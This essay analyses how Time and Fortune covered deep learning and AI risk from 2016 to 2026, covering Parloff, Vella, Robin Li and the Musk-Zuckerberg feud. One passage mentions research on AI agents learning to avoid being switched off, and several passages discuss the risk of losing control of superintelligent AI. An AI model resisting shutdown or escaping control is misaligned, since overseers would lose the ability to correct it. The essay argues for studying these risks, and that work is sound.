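The main article is "The Deep-Learning Revolution" by Roger Parloff. Fortune had run it a year earlier, with the online title *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016). Parloff mainly argued that advances in speech recognition, translation, photo search and self-driving cars all came from the same technique. He explained it with an example from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. In a network that learns to recognise birds, the first layer of units detects edges, the next detects corners where edges meet, and a higher layer responds to a beak-like angle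 near a head-like circle. When the answer is wrong, the network sends corrections back down through the layers. The idea was decades old, but it worked well only once researchers had fast graphics chips and huge collections of labelled pictures.

Much of the article is about money. Investors put more than $1 billion into AI startups in the second quarter of 2016, across 121 funding rounds, up from 21 in the same quarter of 2011. Google had gone from two deep-learning projects in 2012 to more than 1,000. The term "deep learning" came up 81 times in an 83-minute earnings call at the chip maker Nvidia.

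Parloff was more careful about some of these businesses than others. When the startup Enlitic claimed to have outperformed four radiologists at classifying lung nodules, he noted that no one had peer-reviewed the work. But he reported that the founder of Freenome, which was developing a blood test for cancer, had correctly classified five blind samples for a venture capital firm, which then invested. Someone who knew that three of the five samples were cancerous and guessed which ones would be right one time in ten, so the result is very weak evidence that the test works.

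Unlike Fitzpatrick, Parloff connected AlphaGo with the technology on people's phones. He also described how DeepMind had used similar methods to make Google's data centres more energy-efficient. He wrote much less about harm. He suggested that deep learning could predict whether a loan applicant would repay, but did not mention that it might treat some applicants unfairly. Nor did he discuss what would happen to radiologists if computers read scans better than they did. He mentioned the Partnership on AI only in parentheses.

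Parloff did raise loss of control. He asked whether it was time to brace for "the singularity", which he defined as the moment when superintelligent machines start improving themselves without human help, with "terrifying consequences". He answered "Not just yet", arguing that neural networks could recognise patterns but not reason. Readers could check that claim against later progress. By 2023, Li was telling TIME that AI could do "all kinds of logical reasoning" that had been impossible before.

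### Did it matter that the danger was far off?

Time's special edition, a guide to AI for general readers, started from a business magazine's view of the subject. Matt Vella, an editor at Time, wrote the introduction and took much of its framing from Parloff's writing in that magazine. Parloff had written that "all these breakthroughs are, in essence, the same breakthrough", and Vella wrote that they "are, in fact, one big breakthrough". Both compared the moment to the Cambrian explosion, when most kinds of animal appeared.

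Vella promised that the book would not "try to scare you" about the doom that AI "supposedly represents", which he called a crutch for Hollywood. He conceded that some very smart people "legitimately fret", quoting Hawking's statement that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and Musk's remarks that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and that building it was like "summoning the demon". Vella answered "perhaps", but said the singularity was "still nowhere in sight" and that even the most worried people would sooner or later admit it. He traced the fear back to Greek myths, the golem and *Frankenstein*'s author, Mary Shelley.

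This was a fair answer to anyone who expected killer robots within a few years. In 2017 no AI system was close to matching people across the full range of tasks, and films about evil machines are a poor guide to the problem. But Hawking and Musk thought the danger was serious enough to prepare for, without saying it was imminent, and its distance alone doesn't settle whether they were right.

When to start preparing for a danger depends on how long it will take to arrive compared with how long preparation will take. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparation takes 20 years, and that there is a 90 percent chance the danger is at least 20 years away and a 50 percent chance it is at least 40 years away. People who start now have a 90 percent chance of being ready in time, which falls to 50 percent if they wait 20 years. A danger can therefore be "nowhere in sight" and still be worth working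 on.

Vella needed to argue either that preparation would be quick or that there would be plenty of warning, but he argued neither. AlphaGo was a reason to doubt that there would be plenty of warning, since it had reached professional strength years before many experts expected. Stuart Russell had suggested that preparation would be slow when he told AFP that controlling AI would take an entirely new discipline of research.

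A better defence of waiting is that early work may be wasted, because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like. This is a good reason not to spend enormous sums on detailed plans, but a weaker objection to cheap research on problems that already exist in simple form, such as agents learning to avoid being switched off, which Orseau and Armstrong have studied.

Hawking had already answered Vella's objection that spring. In a video for a technology conference, he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, that "we do not yet know which", and that people should do all they could to make it beneficial (TechNode, 2017). Because this argument rests on uncertainty, it doesn't require predicting when powerful AI will arrive. Vella used a more frightening line from 2014, so his readers got Hawking's conclusion without his reasoning.

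Vella also gave no source for his claim that the most worried people admitted the danger was distant. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Musk said at a conference in Texas the following March. Milestone Magazine's *A Positive Position* (2019) quotes him as saying AI could do "vastly more than almost anyone knows" and was improving exponentially.

The history of myths doesn't support Vella's case either. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before there were aircraft, but those stories aren't evidence of whether aircraft are safe. Old stories may explain why the fear of AI is so easy to arouse, but the fear could still be justified.

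The introduction covers more than progress. Vella also told readers about the risk of losing control of AI and named two people who took it seriously, though he raised the risk mainly to set it aside.

### Robin Li, data and the national race

Charlie Campbell's profile of Robin Li appeared online on 18 January 2018 with the headline "Baidu's Robin Li Is Helping China Win the 21st Century". The cover called Li "The Innovator". Campbell used an anecdote to present Li's career as a symbol of China's rise. As ChinaFile shows, the profile opened with Li recalling 1992, when he was a tongue-tied student applying to an American graduate programme. *Time Asia cover labels Baidu's Li 'The Innovator'* (Yao, 2018) reports that the interviewer asked him about computers in China and that he felt embarrassed.

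Meng and Dai reported in *Baidu CEO is ‘more relaxed’* that investors had abandoned Baidu three years earlier because it had missed the shift to smartphones, but were now returning as its bet on AI matured. Baidu had revenue of about $9 billion in the first three quarters of 2017 and spent $1.2 billion on research and development, much of it on AI. In July 2017, China's government had announced its aim to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

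In Yao's summary, Li's case for China was that more data trains better algorithms, and China has an enormous number of people producing data. This is broadly right for speech recognition and search, but not for every kind of AI. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had published three months before the profile, needed no human games, because a program can generate unlimited Go games by itself. A program can't generate real people's searches or voices, so Baidu did have an advantage in those areas.

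If personal data gives a country its lead, privacy rules may weaken that lead. Two months after the profile, Li told a forum in Beijing that Chinese people were "less sensitive about the privacy issue" and often willing to trade privacy for convenience. Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People ‘Less Sensitive’ About Privacy?* (2018) reported that the remark caused tremendous controversy among Chinese internet users, so Li was not speaking for all of them. Neither Yao's summary of Campbell's profile nor the one on the technology site Pandaily mentions privacy or state surveillance, but Campbell may still have raised them.

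Campbell did press Li on censorship. Milestone Magazine quotes Li as replying that if something is illegal, "we should block it". Li added that internet companies would prefer no regulation, but that this was "not practical and not even good for the country". Campbell also asked about Google, which had left China in 2010. In Pandaily's *Robin Li*, Li attributes the departure mainly to Baidu's growing market share and to American companies' slow decisions. That explanation suited Li, whose company took over most of the market, and it leaves out the dispute over censorship and hacking that preceded Google's exit. Pandaily thought parts of the profile were too soft, but not the questions on censorship.

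These questions matter for AI safety because a company that must block whatever its government forbids may also have to use its AI as the government wishes. Campbell's profile therefore covered near-term harm in more detail than Kurzweil's tribute, which had mentioned only an unspecified "peril".

Yao also includes Li's reply to Musk and Hawking, apparently from the same profile. Li compared AI with nuclear weapons, which had killed many people but which humanity had managed to control. The comparison supports Li less than he seems to have thought, and is a reason to work hard on safety, because countries have controlled nuclear weapons only through decades of treaties, inspections and deterrence, and a good deal of luck.

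Musk had used the same comparison in an interview with Li almost three years earlier. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes him: "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult." Musk concluded that vastly more effort should go into AI safety than into advancing AI.

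### The 2026 interview

Campbell met Li again in November 2025, while reporting Time's Person of the Year feature on the "Architects of AI". Time's 2018 headline had presented Li as helping China win. In *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, Campbell (2026) instead asked whether it was helpful for the US to talk about AI as an arms race, and whether its rush to win was "reckless".

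Li said that Americans treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) like the Manhattan Project, while Chinese companies cared more about applications such as cheaper manufacturing. He was not convinced there would ever be one model "better than anyone at every aspect". This is a very demanding definition of AGI, and an AI system could be dangerous without meeting it. Li also had a commercial reason to play down the race for the most powerful model because, by his own account, China was two or three generations behind on chips and Baidu couldn't match Google's or OpenAI's spending.

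On regulation, Li wanted guardrails but thought governments should stay "a half step back", watching how the technology develops before they write rules. Campbell then asked about jobs. Li's approach can work for Baidu's driverless taxis, where a regulator can learn from an accident and change the rules. It is a bad way to handle the risk of losing control of AI, because people might not get a second chance.

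In 2018 Li had said that nobody could stop the trend and that the answer was to keep innovating. He was now more candid about jobs, saying he expected AI to put "downward pressure" on employment in the near term. His example of new work was labelling data to train AI, in centres that employed thousands of people, a small number for a country of China's size.

Campbell also asked about energy use, but the condensed interview Time published contains no questions about censorship, surveillance or privacy. Time was now asking more about the pace of AI and less about the Chinese state's power over the companies that build it.

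### Warnings as a separate story

Vella and Campbell put warnings and advances in the same piece. News reporters often had less reason to do so, because a famous person's warning was a story in itself. Searches found no separate Time reports from 2016 to 2018 on Hawking's or Musk's warnings, autonomous weapons, or AI and jobs. Such reports may well have existed, so the searches don't show whether Time's reporters cited AlphaGo when they covered the dangers of AI.

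In July 2017, Fortune covered a dispute over artificial intelligence between Elon Musk and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, described how Zuckerberg criticised Musk's views during a live broadcast while smoking meat in his backyard. Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, opened with "Popcorn, please" and reported Musk's reply that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

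Fortune (2017) noted that on the day of Musk's reply, Zuckerberg mentioned a prize-winning Facebook paper on computer vision, as if to prove that he knew the subject. The exchange didn't cover whether the paper's result made AI more or less dangerous.

The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) also used the same quarrel to introduce readers to the Asilomar conference, where AI researchers had met to discuss the risks of their work. It quoted the computer scientist Bart Selman, who said of the powerful systems researchers were creating, "we cannot understand their impact". The New York Times had almost a year to prepare its article, while Fortune's reporters wrote theirs on the day.

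### Was Time typical?

Two studies suggest that Time's emphasis on progress and business was common. One of them, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, examined 30 years of New York Times articles, up to mid-2016, and had crowd workers rate the passages that mentioned AI. It found that coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. But worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in recent years, so the newspaper's readers would have read about the dangers more often by the time of the Lee Sedol match.

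*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets over the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Parloff's article, with its chip makers, investors and company scientists, fits this pattern. But a few pieces from Time can't show what share of its coverage was like this, and neither study included the magazine.

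Time's later publications treated the danger very differently from Vella. A more recent special edition, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes articles titled "Could AI Engineer a Pandemic?" and "Golden Age or Existential Risk? AI Leaders Disagree". The blurb for another edition with the same title includes the phrase "The Promise & The Perils". Hinton, whose bird example had helped Parloff explain deep learning, wrote an essay for the magazine in December 2025 headlined *We May Survive* (Hinton, 2025).

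The best-known example is Time's cover of 12 June 2023, which had the headline "The End of Humanity" and the question "How real is the risk?" The headline was as frightening as anything in the films Vella had complained about. But the question was better than Vella's, because it was about how likely the danger was and not just whether it was already visible.
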